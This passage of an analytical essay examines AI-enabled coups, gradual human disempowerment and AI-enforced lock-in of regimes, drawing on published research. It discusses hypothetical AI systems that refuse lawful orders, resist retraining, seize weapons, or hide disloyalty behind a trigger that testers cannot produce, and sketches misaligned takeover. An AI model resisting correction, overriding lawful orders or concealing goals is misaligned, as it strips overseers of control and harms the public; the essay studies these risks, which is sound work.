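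Retraining can also remove a model's refusals. A general can't quickly change a soldier's conscience, but whoever controls a model's training can remove its objections, as GPT-4's designers could. Developers therefore have to decide what a model should do if its controllers try to retrain it for a coup. If it accepts the change, the safeguard disappears once the plotters control the training process. If it resists, the safeguard might survive the coup, but then nobody can correct a model whose values turn out to be bad, and resistance to correction is a large part of what makes a misaligned takeover so hard to undo.

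A model with good values could also be wrong about what is happening. Davidson and colleagues ask what AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. They note that AI often knows less about its situation than a person would and is easier to deceive. A plotter could use false news to persuade it that the elected government was staging a coup.

Errors like this could easily outnumber the correct alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 disputed orders is part of a real coup, and a model refuses 95% of those orders but also refuses 2% of lawful ones. It would then refuse about 21 lawful orders for every coup order it refuses. That may be tolerable if a refusal only means that a person must review the order or do the job, although even a pause could be disastrous in wartime. It would be intolerable if the model instead responded by seizing weapons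 or locking officials out of their own systems.

Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to object and refuse to help, but not to lie to its legitimate overseers, sabotage their work, escape their control or resist being shut down. If thieves steal the model, or Anthropic's own official processes engage in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but it still should not fight retraining. This limits the damage that a mistaken or misaligned model could do, but a determined plotter with access to the training process can eventually get a model that obeys. Preventing that requires security and approval rules that keep any small group from retraining the model.

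Making AI correctable by a procedure instead of by a person could ease this conflict. An army's systems might accept new training only if the defence ministry, a court and a legislative committee all approved it. A president could not retrain them alone, but the three bodies could still fix a fault together. After a coup, however, the president might arrest the judges or force them to approve new training. A foreign approver would be much harder to coerce, though few governments would give another country a veto over their army's software.

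If the people who could approve changes to the AI systems had been killed and nobody could replace them, the systems would keep the values they had on the day of the coup. That would help if they had refused to take part, because the usurper could not change their values. But if they had a hidden flaw and had obeyed, it would be a serious obstacle to later reform. A reformer who came to power could order an ordinary obedient army to stand down, but these systems might treat that order as another coup.

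## Humans in office without real influence

People could also lose control of their governments without a coup. If AI did nearly all the work of running a country, officials might be unable to change the country's direction, and voters might be unable to make them. This could happen even if elections continued, ministers kept the right to overrule any AI system, and every system did what its operator asked. The slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state is called gradual disempowerment. It is a problem for the recoverability argument, which assumes that people who remain in charge can correct what has gone wrong.

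### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions have served people partly because they couldn't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. Votes and consumer choices also influence institutions, but they have more effect when the institution needs the people making them. AI could end that need. Kulveit and colleagues think people would then lose influence, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

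Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this can reinforce itself. Once some companies run their operations with AI, rivals need AI to keep up, and eventually a company that insists on human managers loses business. People give up control through a series of small, individually sensible decisions to save time or money, without anyone deciding to give it up.

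AI could come to produce most of the culture that people read, watch and discuss. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, is sceptical of much of the argument but finds this part important. Until now, a culture that stopped its members from working productively would have struggled to survive. If people's work no longer matters, ideas that are bad for people can spread without threatening the culture's survival.

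The state stops needing people as AI takes over the work of officials and soldiers, and AI companies replace workers as its main source of revenue.

Each loss can speed up the others. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying for favourable laws, a government that relies on their taxes has reason to pass them, and a public that gets its news and companionship from AI may not object. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this process starts with culture, because people's values determine how they govern the economy and the state. It cites social media algorithms as an early example, though researchers disagree about how much these algorithms have changed people's politics.

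Davidson asks why the three systems, which all serve people reasonably well today, wouldn't keep each other that way. People with money and votes could pay for culture they value and elect governments that protect their money. The argument therefore needs something that pushes all three systems away from serving people, and competition is the most plausible candidate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that this push could come before AI replaces anyone. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. However, evidence from individual conversations can't show that whole societies will change in this way.

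### A state that no longer needs its workers' taxes

In an example with invented numbers, a country taxes wages at 40% and profits at 15%. AI then triples the size of its economy but cuts total wages by three-quarters.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 60 | 15 |
| Total profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax from wages | 24 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 6 | 42.75 |
| Total revenue | 30 | 48.75 |
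| Share of revenue from wages | 80% | 12% |

Suppose the finance ministry can afford one of two programmes, each costing 1.5 a year. Job training would raise wages by 10%, and new power stations for data centres would raise profits by 10%. Before AI, training brings in 2.4 in extra tax and the power stations 0.6, so only training covers its cost. After AI, training brings in 0.6 and the power stations 4.3. The power stations are now the ministry's better financial choice, even though nobody there is hostile to workers.

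Workers also can no longer put much pressure on the government by striking. Before AI, the government would have lost 8% of its revenue if a tenth of workers had refused to work for a year, but now it would lose about 1%. A threat by the largest AI company to move abroad would be far more serious.

The government is more than 60% richer, so it could easily pay everyone a generous income, and voters could still demand one. But people would then depend for their living on a government that hardly needed them.

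### How far the comparison with oil states holds

A rentier state is one whose government lives largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses such states as a warning about AI. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for at least the last two. The Gulf monarchies have generally used oil money to keep their citizens fairly comfortable while taxing them lightly. Taxes in the Gulf raise less than 5% of GDP, compared with about 25% in advanced economies, according to the Belfer Center. The Gulf is a closer warning for rich countries, where people could live well but have little say in how they are governed.

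Most research finds that oil helps autocracies survive. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) reports that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. The usual explanation is that such governments can keep taxes low and buy off opponents. Ross also describes a field experiment in Indonesia which suggests that taxes affect how closely citizens watch their government. A "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more, but a "windfall" treatment did not.

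*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged this research. It used data going back to 1800, controlled for lasting differences between countries, and found no sign that oil prevents democracy. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s and collecting profits that foreign companies had previously kept. *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) similarly finds that the effect comes from government revenue rather than from resource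 income itself.

So the comparison depends on who gets the money from AI. An oil field can't move, but *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) notes that companies can avoid corporate tax by shifting profits and intellectual property elsewhere. A government that failed to tax AI companies would more closely resemble an oil-producing state before it nationalised its oil. Workers still would not regain their influence, because the government would need to please the companies that had the money.

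The evidence is also much clearer for autocracies than for democracies. Ross finds that studies disagree about whether oil makes existing democracies more or less stable, and Norway was democratic long before it found oil and remains so. Oil states are therefore weak evidence that AI revenue would end democracy, but better evidence that a country which had already lost its democracy would struggle to get it back, which matters more for recoverability.

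The comparison with oil states may understate the danger in one way. The Crown Center for Middle East Studies points out that the revolutions of 2011 and 2019 cast doubt on parts of rentier-state theory, since oil-funded benefits had not made people passive. Those governments still relied on human soldiers and officials. A state that ran on AI might need neither taxpayers nor soldiers, and no oil state has been in that position.

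### Officials who approve what AI prepares

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which elections are still held, but representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. Politicians keep rushing to deal with visible emergencies and ignore people's slow loss of influence. The scenario isn't evidence, but it shows how people could lose influence with little change to formal institutions.

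An official can have full formal control over AI systems but little effective control. Suppose a health minister's AI systems draft 1,000 decisions a year, of which 50 are harmful, and she can veto any of them. If she recognises only 20% of the harmful ones, has a workable alternative for half of those, and gets the alternative carried out as intended 80% of the time, she corrects four harmful decisions a year, or 8%. This could happen even if the systems never deceive her, because the decisions may be too complicated for her to judge and the people who could have given her a second opinion may have left the department years ago.

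Replacing a minister wouldn't help much, because her successor would have the same AI systems, the same advice and the same few hours to read it. Policy could therefore stay the same even if the country elected a new government every four years.

Kulveit gives the British monarchy as an example of formal power with little real influence. The United Kingdom still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how they are set or spent. A commenter objects that English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up more power partly because they knew what could happen if they resisted. The example shows that an office can continue after losing its power, but it is poor evidence that the power can be lost without a fight.

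### Why the loss might be permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they have lost it for good. Disempowerment is permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore human influence. A country whose ministers approve everything put before them might still recover if enough people could take back the work.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to be global and permanent, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. By the time people object, a strike may no longer disrupt much. Governments could use AI to influence culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise. A country that put humans back in charge could also fall behind those that didn't.

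How far an economy under human control would fall behind depends on whether that control slows its growth every year or reduces its output only once. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one without human review grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 25%. After 50 years, the economy with human review produces only 12% of their combined output. If review instead reduces its output by 10% once, and it then grows as fast as its rival, it still produces 47%. Critics of the argument expect something like the second case, because an aligned AI could compete as hard as any other and still let people decide what to do with the proceeds. Defenders of the argument expect people to keep facing new choices between speed and control.

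*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A war, a financial crisis or a political backlash could slow the replacement of people and give them time to respond.

### Whether people would defend their interests

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people would still own the capital even if they earned no wages. If AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. AI could also invest on people's behalf. Davidson accepts that most people might lose influence this way, but sees this as power concentration among humans.

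Kulveit replies that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Another commenter adds that this would matter more if people could no longer earn wages, because someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but then they would have nothing. These replies suggest that ordinary shareholders would be vulnerable, but they are less convincing about the richest owners, who might have a good deal of influence over the state.

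Davidson also expects leaders to have truthful, superhuman AI advisers. If Chinese and American leaders and a few chief executives were about to lose control, these advisers would warn them, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions even now, since a president or chief executive often has to serve the organisation to keep the job. He expects a government's AI to be loyal to the institution, leaving officials to approve its decisions. If it were loyal to the president instead, the country would be moving towards a personal dictatorship.

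Warnings might not be enough. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that leaders might knowingly let AI take over in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power first, and that each leader who did would put pressure on the rest. Davidson describes a world in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells them unwelcome truths. He finds this more convincing than he expected but still unlikely, partly because companies would have good reasons to want honest AI for their own use.

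The last objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Davidson thinks people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and could use AI to help solve it. This is an advantage over a coup, which may be obvious only after it has succeeded. But people have the most influence at the start, when the harm is hardest to see, and they may want change most when they can no longer do much about it. Under the token tax proposal, governments would address this by taxing AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could fund people's incomes, but it would also make governments depend on AI revenue sooner, so voters would need to secure lasting rights to the money at the same time.

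### Neither human-directed nor misaligned

In the purest form of gradual disempowerment, nobody brings it about on purpose and each AI system does roughly what its operator intends, so it is neither a human-directed catastrophe nor a misaligned AI takeover. Davidson thinks the convincing versions involve either misaligned AI or power concentration. Kulveit disagrees, at least if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. If "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, he would accept that the problem was misalignment.

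The recoverability argument depends on the narrower meaning of alignment, because an AI that served all of humanity would not help a dictator. Alignment in that sense could leave this danger in place or even increase it, since people will hand more work to systems they can rely on.

The break-even model can include gradual disempowerment as a third outcome. Suppose a misaligned takeover is worth 0.3 and a permanent tyranny 0.1, as before, and the world has an even chance of recovering from a human-directed catastrophe. If alignment removes 10 percentage points of takeover risk and adds 6 points of human-directed risk, the net gain is 4.3% of the value of a good future. If it also adds 5 points of risk of gradual disempowerment, which is worth 0.3 if permanent and has a 20% chance of being reversed, the gain falls to 1.5%.

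Davidson would consider those 5 points far too many. He guesses that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration. If alignment adds only 0.6 points to the risk that all humans are disempowered, a tenth of what it adds to human-directed risk, the gain is about 4%.

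## A dominant power that uses AI to make its rules permanent

Foreign enemies, ageing rulers, social change and rebellion brought down past dictatorships. A group that used AI to seize one state would still have foreign enemies, but a dominant power that no rival could challenge militarily or economically might escape all four threats. A human-directed catastrophe could then be as permanent as a misaligned takeover, and successful alignment would have helped make it so.

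The technical case that a dominant power could use AI to make its rules permanent is fairly strong. It is much less certain that the AI would stay loyal long enough, or that rulers would want their rules to be permanent.

### How AI could preserve a regime's values

*AGI and Lock-in* makes this case in the most detail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that once AGI exists, people could build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their argument requires only human-level AI, not superintelligence.

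Founders have always struggled to tell later generations exactly what they wanted. Writing preserves only a small part of what its writers thought, so nobody can work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have made of dilemmas created by new technology. An AI system could discuss a huge number of hard cases with a regime's founders and answer questions on their behalf long after they died. If scientists learned to run a copy of a person's brain on a computer, later officials could consult copies of the founders.

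Digital records can also last without errors. Suppose random damage has a 1% chance of changing a given bit in any one copy of a record between checks, and the regime always uses the value found in most of its copies. With three copies, the chance of a wrong bit is about 3 in 10,000. With five it is about 1 in 100,000, and with eleven about 4 in 10 billion. These figures assume that each copy fails independently, which would not be true if one meteor could hit them all. But if the regime spreads its copies across the world, only a global disaster or a deliberate effort could destroy every one.

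The regime then needs AI that pursues the stored goal. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than the alignment problem as people usually describe it. A dominant regime can ban competing systems, so it can use slow, expensive AI that it has studied thoroughly. Small errors would also be tolerable. For example, a system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction doesn't have to judge every borderline case exactly as the founders would have.

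Even if a regime stores its values perfectly, its working AI systems could still drift from them, because those systems have to learn about the world and what they learn could change their goals. The proposed remedy is to consult fresh copies of the original AI. Suppose the regime's founding rules forbid private armies, and three centuries later a company wants to build machines that deflect asteroids. The regime could start many copies, give them the facts in different orders and let them debate whether the machines count as an army. If the copies agree, the regime accepts their verdict. If their answers depend on which argument they heard first, it can refuse permission to be safe.

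A very cautious regime could even train simple AI systems to recognise arguments that tend to change its other systems' values, and keep the other systems from seeing them. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

Most of the regime's AI would still have to learn on the job. The regime could reset these systems often, have less experienced copies supervise them, and examine their internal activity for doubts about the regime's principles. Ordinary tests would not be enough, because a disloyal system could act loyal until it received a signal that the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. So the regime would have to watch its systems most closely when something unprecedented happened.

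Finally, the regime must stop anyone else from overthrowing it. It would need to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, growing into a comparable power, or leaving for parts of space that it doesn't control. Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost of an extreme method, in which a human-level AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. But computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. If it became 30 times cheaper each decade for two decades, the cost would fall below $800 billion a year, less than 1% of what the world produces today. Current chip technology is approaching physical limits, so prices may not fall that fast,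 but the regime could probably manage with far less surveillance.

Natural disasters would not help the regime's opponents much. Pandemic diseases don't infect computers, and after a large asteroid impact an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

Such a regime might not need much censorship. Past dictators feared ideas because soldiers and officials could come to believe them, but this regime would not rely on human soldiers or officials.

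### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but say little about whether anyone is likely to build one. They assume that AGI exists and that someone who wants stability has had time to develop a suitable kind. They also assume the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. It could gain that dominance if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up.

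They regard the arguments about storing values and suppressing rivals as solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of change. They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate and so avoid most of what might change its values. A regime that lasted trillions of years would have to leave Earth before the Sun destroyed it, and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think even this is more likely than not to be possible.

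The recoverability argument concerns a world where alignment works at least well enough for people to carry out their plans with AI. Such a world already has much of what a dominant power needs to lock in its rules. It may not have everything, because permanent rule requires AI that stays loyal indefinitely, while a robot army has to obey for only a few weeks to win a coup.

The same methods could also serve good ends by making an institution stable against everything except a chosen source of change, such as elections or moral reflection. For example, people could use loyal AI to ensure that their votes always counted and that nobody ever abolished voting. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability of this kind may be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values. Recovery therefore depends on whether a permanent institution leaves its people a way to change it.

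### Rulers who do not die and subjects who do not object

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought's William MacAskill builds on this case by describing a dominant power that gives an AGI the job of enforcing a constitution and designs every military and police robot to obey it. The regime reloads the original AGI to settle questions of interpretation. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

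MacAskill adds several ways change could stop, most of which don't require a written constitution. Rulers might stop dying, because medicine ends ageing or because they live on as software. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Finnveden and colleagues point out a weakness in such plans, which is that people care about themselves in particular. Each copy of Stalin might want to be the one in charge. AI designed to serve one goal would probably be more reliable than copies of a dictator.

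Rulers could also design their subjects to sincerely support them. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems, with preferences chosen by their makers, and that parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictatorship like this wouldn't need secret police, because it would have no subjects who want change, which even the harshest past regimes never fully achieved.

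Even without a dictator, people could freeze values by designing each new generation to share their moral views. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, ordinary, well-meaning parents could end moral progress by making sure their children shared their views.

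People might even make their own beliefs permanent. With a good enough understanding of the brain, or of the code of a digital mind, a religious zealot could choose never to doubt again. Members of a political party might do the same to prove their loyalty, and social pressure could spread the practice well beyond extremists. Some of these changes would be self-sustaining, since someone who wants to obey a teacher and also wants to keep wanting it has no reason to undo the change. The recoverability argument depends on rulers changing their minds, which this technology would let them prevent.

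New inventions have often upset old regimes, but this would also become less likely, because a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything useful would have few inventions left to make. Advanced AI could forecast much better than today's governments, so rulers would be less likely to lose power through a blunder, as Hitler did. Reaching this stage would take time, and the regime would first have to survive years that could be extremely turbulent.

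### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime can become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can at first be very confident of only ten years in power. They use those years to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because each period in power lets the regime secure a longer one, and it may never lose power.

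Suppose a regime has a 30% chance of falling in its first period and that this risk halves in each later period. The table compares it with a regime whose risk stays at 30%. The periods double in length, as in MacAskill's example.

| Period | Years since the start | Risk in this period, if it halves | Chance of surviving so far, if risk halves | Chance of surviving so far, if risk stays at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
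| 1 | 10 | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 30 | 15% | 60% | 49% |
| 3 | 70 | 7.5% | 55% | 34% |
| 4 | 150 | 3.8% | 53% | 24% |
| 5 | 310 | 1.9% | 52% | 17% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 0.06% | 51% | 3% |

The regime whose risk of collapse declines has about a 51% chance of never collapsing. The other has less than a 3% chance of surviving ten periods and will certainly collapse eventually.

Opponents of the first regime have to act early. About nine-tenths of its total chance of falling comes in the first 70 years, within a human lifetime. If it survives the first 30 years, it has an 86% chance of lasting forever.

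The result also depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose it is 30% in the first period, 15% in the second, 10% in the third and, in general, 30% divided by the number of the period. The regime then has a 38% chance of surviving ten periods but no chance of surviving forever, so a long record of increasing stability doesn't prove that a regime is permanent.

Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar gradual process and give reasons to expect leaders to begin it. Leaders could work toward permanent stability in stages, starting before all the technology was ready and before they had decided which values to preserve. AGI might also speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would have to make society far more stable just to live out their natural lifespans. A government could therefore build monitoring systems and loyal AI for defense, and later find that making its rule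 permanent would take little more effort.

Lock-in could begin before the technology for it exists. MacAskill speculates that the founders of the United States may have begun one. If the country leads in superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on its constitutional values, the values of a once fragile republic would become close to permanent. If lock-in can start that early, the last good chance to stop a bad regime might also come before the regime has any means of ruling forever.

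### If the regime's AI does not stay loyal

Permanent rule needs exceptionally reliable alignment, but the difficulty of alignment is not a good reason for hope. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if people fail to align advanced AI, misaligned AI systems are likely to run the world, and ordinary human politics would not return. A dictator's AI could also prove misaligned after decades of apparent loyalty, when it already controlled the army and the economy.

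Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime's AI has a 70% chance of staying loyal permanently. When it doesn't, people regain control half the time and the AI takes over for itself the other half. In the break-even model, a permanent tyranny was worth 0.1, a misaligned takeover 0.3 and a recovered world 1. The regime then has an expected value of 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.3 for an immediate takeover. Counting every failure of loyalty as a recovery would raise the regime's value to 0.37 and reverse the conclusion.

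The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would keep its values for so long. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that being immortal isn't enough to have stable values. Companies, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it needs constant changes and tends to decay. Hanson also thinks there are many good reasons to doubt that an AI's values would be a separate part that learning can't affect, as some people expect.

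Companies and nations are imperfect comparisons because they change partly as people with new ideas replace old members. Software decays largely because the systems around it change, and a dominant power could slow those changes if it accepted stagnation. Finnveden and colleagues allow that values and learning may be hard to separate, so they rely on resets and fresh copies.

Hanson's objection is stronger when many systems share the same error. Suppose 101 AI systems vote on every important decision, and each has a 10% chance of having drifted on its own. The chance that a majority has drifted is practically zero. But suppose there is also a 1% chance each century that something changes all of them in the same way, such as a persuasive argument or an unnoticed flaw in the original. The regime then has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years,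 it would have to keep this shared risk below about 0.007% a century, and it could never observe enough centuries to confirm that the risk was that low.

That is a good reason to doubt claims about regimes lasting millions or trillions of years. It is less comforting for people living under the regime, since 6,900 years is longer than all of written history.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents can move across borders and copy themselves, so national police cannot easily contain them. States also cannot punish them, because they do not fear prison. Veitch thinks they can only simulate loyalty to a party or a nation, and that authoritarian governments will find them impossible to align reliably. Veitch also expects AI to leave more citizens of these states unemployed and resentful, while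 competition for growth exposes their governments to the booms and crashes of the world economy.

Most of this is a prediction that alignment will fail. A ruler doesn't need to punish an AI that reliably pursues the regime's goals, and simulated loyalty would serve the ruler as well as real loyalty if the AI always behaved loyally. If Veitch is right that governments cannot control autonomous AI, democracies can't control it either, as he himself argues, so the people might not benefit when a dictator loses control. The point about unemployed citizens is a better reason to expect recovery, but only while those citizens can hurt the regime. A global power would also have no foreign competitors to keep up with.

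Research on existing systems offers little evidence that AI weakens authoritarian rule, at least for now. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across regime types and finds recurring choices in design and use that can strengthen coercion, weaken accountability and help governments act against dissent before it occurs. These choices include combining data on a massive scale, linking civilian and military systems, and leaving gaps in oversight. The systems didn't need to be especially advanced or accurate to have these effects, and the patterns did not correspond closely to regime type. The comparison doesn't show whether authoritarian regimes will last longer, but it suggests that they can benefit from AI long before it is reliable enough for lock-in.

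### Whether rivals would remain

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because it might bring lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of that argument. He thinks technology could plausibly remove most sources of change, including death, disorder and natural disasters, but he is much less sure it could remove competition between societies. Even a government with complete control at home could face an attack from abroad.

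Competition might still end in several ways. Whoever first built AI that automates research could gain the equivalent of centuries of progress and defeat everyone else. Major powers might divide up space and agree to leave each other alone. Or attackers might stand to lose so much that nobody attacks.

Hanson mainly doubts that one power would take over at all. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios seems capable of producing permanent rule, the one in which a single AI very suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else, and he has long considered that unlikely. He finds a world of many competing immortals just as easy to imagine. MacAskill's later work relies less on a single AI and suggests that during very rapid progress, even a small lead could make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest.

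Hanson also objects that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't last for ever. This is a fair objection to the word "permanent", but a billion years is too long to wait for a chance to recover. Finnveden and colleagues expect no contact with aliens within the next few million years.

Rivals can also survive without bringing any change. MacAskill points out that if defence becomes much easier than attack, several powers could each keep their territory indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage for limited periods, until someone found a better way to attack. In space, the advantage might be permanent. Sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output, so whoever is richest or quickest when settlement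 begins could hold most resources for good.

In an 80,000 Hours episode on war in space, Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of why defenders would have the advantage. Suppose two civilisations have filled neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. A laser arrives without warning, but the attacker has to aim it using information 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it will miss targets that move at random. A missile can steer, but at 90% of the speed of light it gives the defender up to about 250,000 years to notice it and push it off course. An invasion fleet has to slow down on arrival, which makes it very visible.

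Only spread-out civilisations with mature technology have these advantages. A civilisation on a single planet would be easy to hit, so the analysis applies little to a dictatorship's early years on Earth, when outsiders might still defeat it. But if several tyrannies survived that period and settled different regions of space, competition between them might never free anyone.

Karnofsky also suggests that if competition continues, it might favour beings that are aggressive and do little except work and acquire resources. Such a world would keep changing, but in a predictable general direction that nobody had chosen. To recover, people need enough competition to bring down a bad regime, but not so much that they can't choose what replaces it.

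### Whether rulers would bind themselves

A ruler who could make the regime's rules permanent might decide not to. Finnveden and colleagues consider it possible that almost nobody would build an extremely stable institution whose goals even its founders could not later change. People know they sometimes make mistakes, and a dictator in particular may dislike being bound by a constitution.

This makes some kinds of lock-in less likely, but it helps everyone else less, because a ruler can leave the goals open and fix only who gets to choose them. If an AI system always did what the ruler currently wanted, an ageless dictator could become kinder or crueller while nobody else had any say.

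Another reason for hope is that careful thinkers might eventually reach similar moral conclusions from very different starting points. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if this is true, regimes that kept doing serious philosophy could preserve only some values. A tyranny that began with bad values might then reason its way out of them, but only if it allowed the inquiry. A regime whose main aim was to avoid change could forbid it.

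Rulers may also bind themselves for reasons other than fanaticism. People who share power but don't trust each other could build an AI to enforce their bargain so that none of them could break it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country could make an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country itself. That would make foreign intervention even more dangerous. Many of these commitments would look sensible at the time, and the people making them might have no wish to rule forever.

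Karnofsky notes that a government able to lock in a society won't necessarily do so. But he also sees an imbalance over long periods, because an open society can always become a closed one, while a few years of closed government might be enough to close it permanently. If the chance of permanent closure were 0.1% a year, an invented figure, it would be 63% over a thousand years. An open society would need to reduce that risk over time, much as it would need to reduce the risk of repeated attacks.

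### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. In other words, he guesses that events this century will resolve about a third of our uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be. He thinks most of the reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

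The estimated one-third fall in variance could come from a good constitution that lasted or a fair division of space, as well as from tyranny, so it is not a one-in-three chance of permanent tyranny. Two-thirds of the variance would remain, and because variance uses squared distances, the typical spread of outcomes would narrow by only about 18%.

MacAskill does not derive the figure from a model, and it depends on his view that AGI will probably arrive this century and cause explosive technological progress. It is still a more useful summary of the case than the talk of trillions of years, because MacAskill takes lock-in very seriously and yet expects most of the uncertainty about the future to outlast the century.

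### Making commitments temporary

Most proposals for preventing lock-in aim to stop the seizure of power that would precede it. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview by the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, lists measures such as audits for secret loyalties, human control of weapons and limits on surveillance. A few proposals address permanence itself, and would apply even to institutions set up legitimately and with good intentions.

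Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join.

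If AI compressed a century of change into each decade, a 20-year law would last through two centuries' worth of change, which could be far too long. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. It thinks temporary rules make most sense for questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space. It also proposes delaying large-scale space settlement, which would postpone when the first claims become permanent.

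MacAskill argues in a February 2026 interview with Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses about a good future would also lock in errors that nobody can see yet. LawAI, a legal research organisation, uses the term "radical optionality" for research and policy designed to preserve flexibility while AI's course is uncertain.

Temporary commitments let good rules expire as well as bad ones. If a law comes up for renewal every 20 years and has an 80% chance of being renewed each time, it has only a 33% chance of surviving five renewals. That may be fine for rules about asteroid mining, but it would be a poor way to protect the right to vote. An expiry date also has no effect if the AI that enforces a law keeps enforcing it after that date. The developers would have to design the systems to give up their authority when the law expires, and someone else would need enough power to take over.

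Some useful agreements may also have to be made early and last a long time. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining complete dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side values every tenfold increase equally, this gamble is worth the same as a certain 100 units. An agreement to split the resources would give each side 5,000, so both should strongly prefer it. Once one side knows that it will win, it no longer has a reason to share.

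Such a deal could prevent a single dominant power from arising, but the two sides would need a way to enforce it. They might grow at the same pace and monitor each other, so that neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating, or they might build AI systems to enforce the deal. Forethought mentions an expiry date as a more modest option, but if a power-sharing deal expired after one side had pulled ahead, that side could seize the remaining power. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes other safeguards for early agreements of any kind, including a limit on the share of future resources that anyone can stake and a way to cancel deals that were clearly mistaken when they were made.

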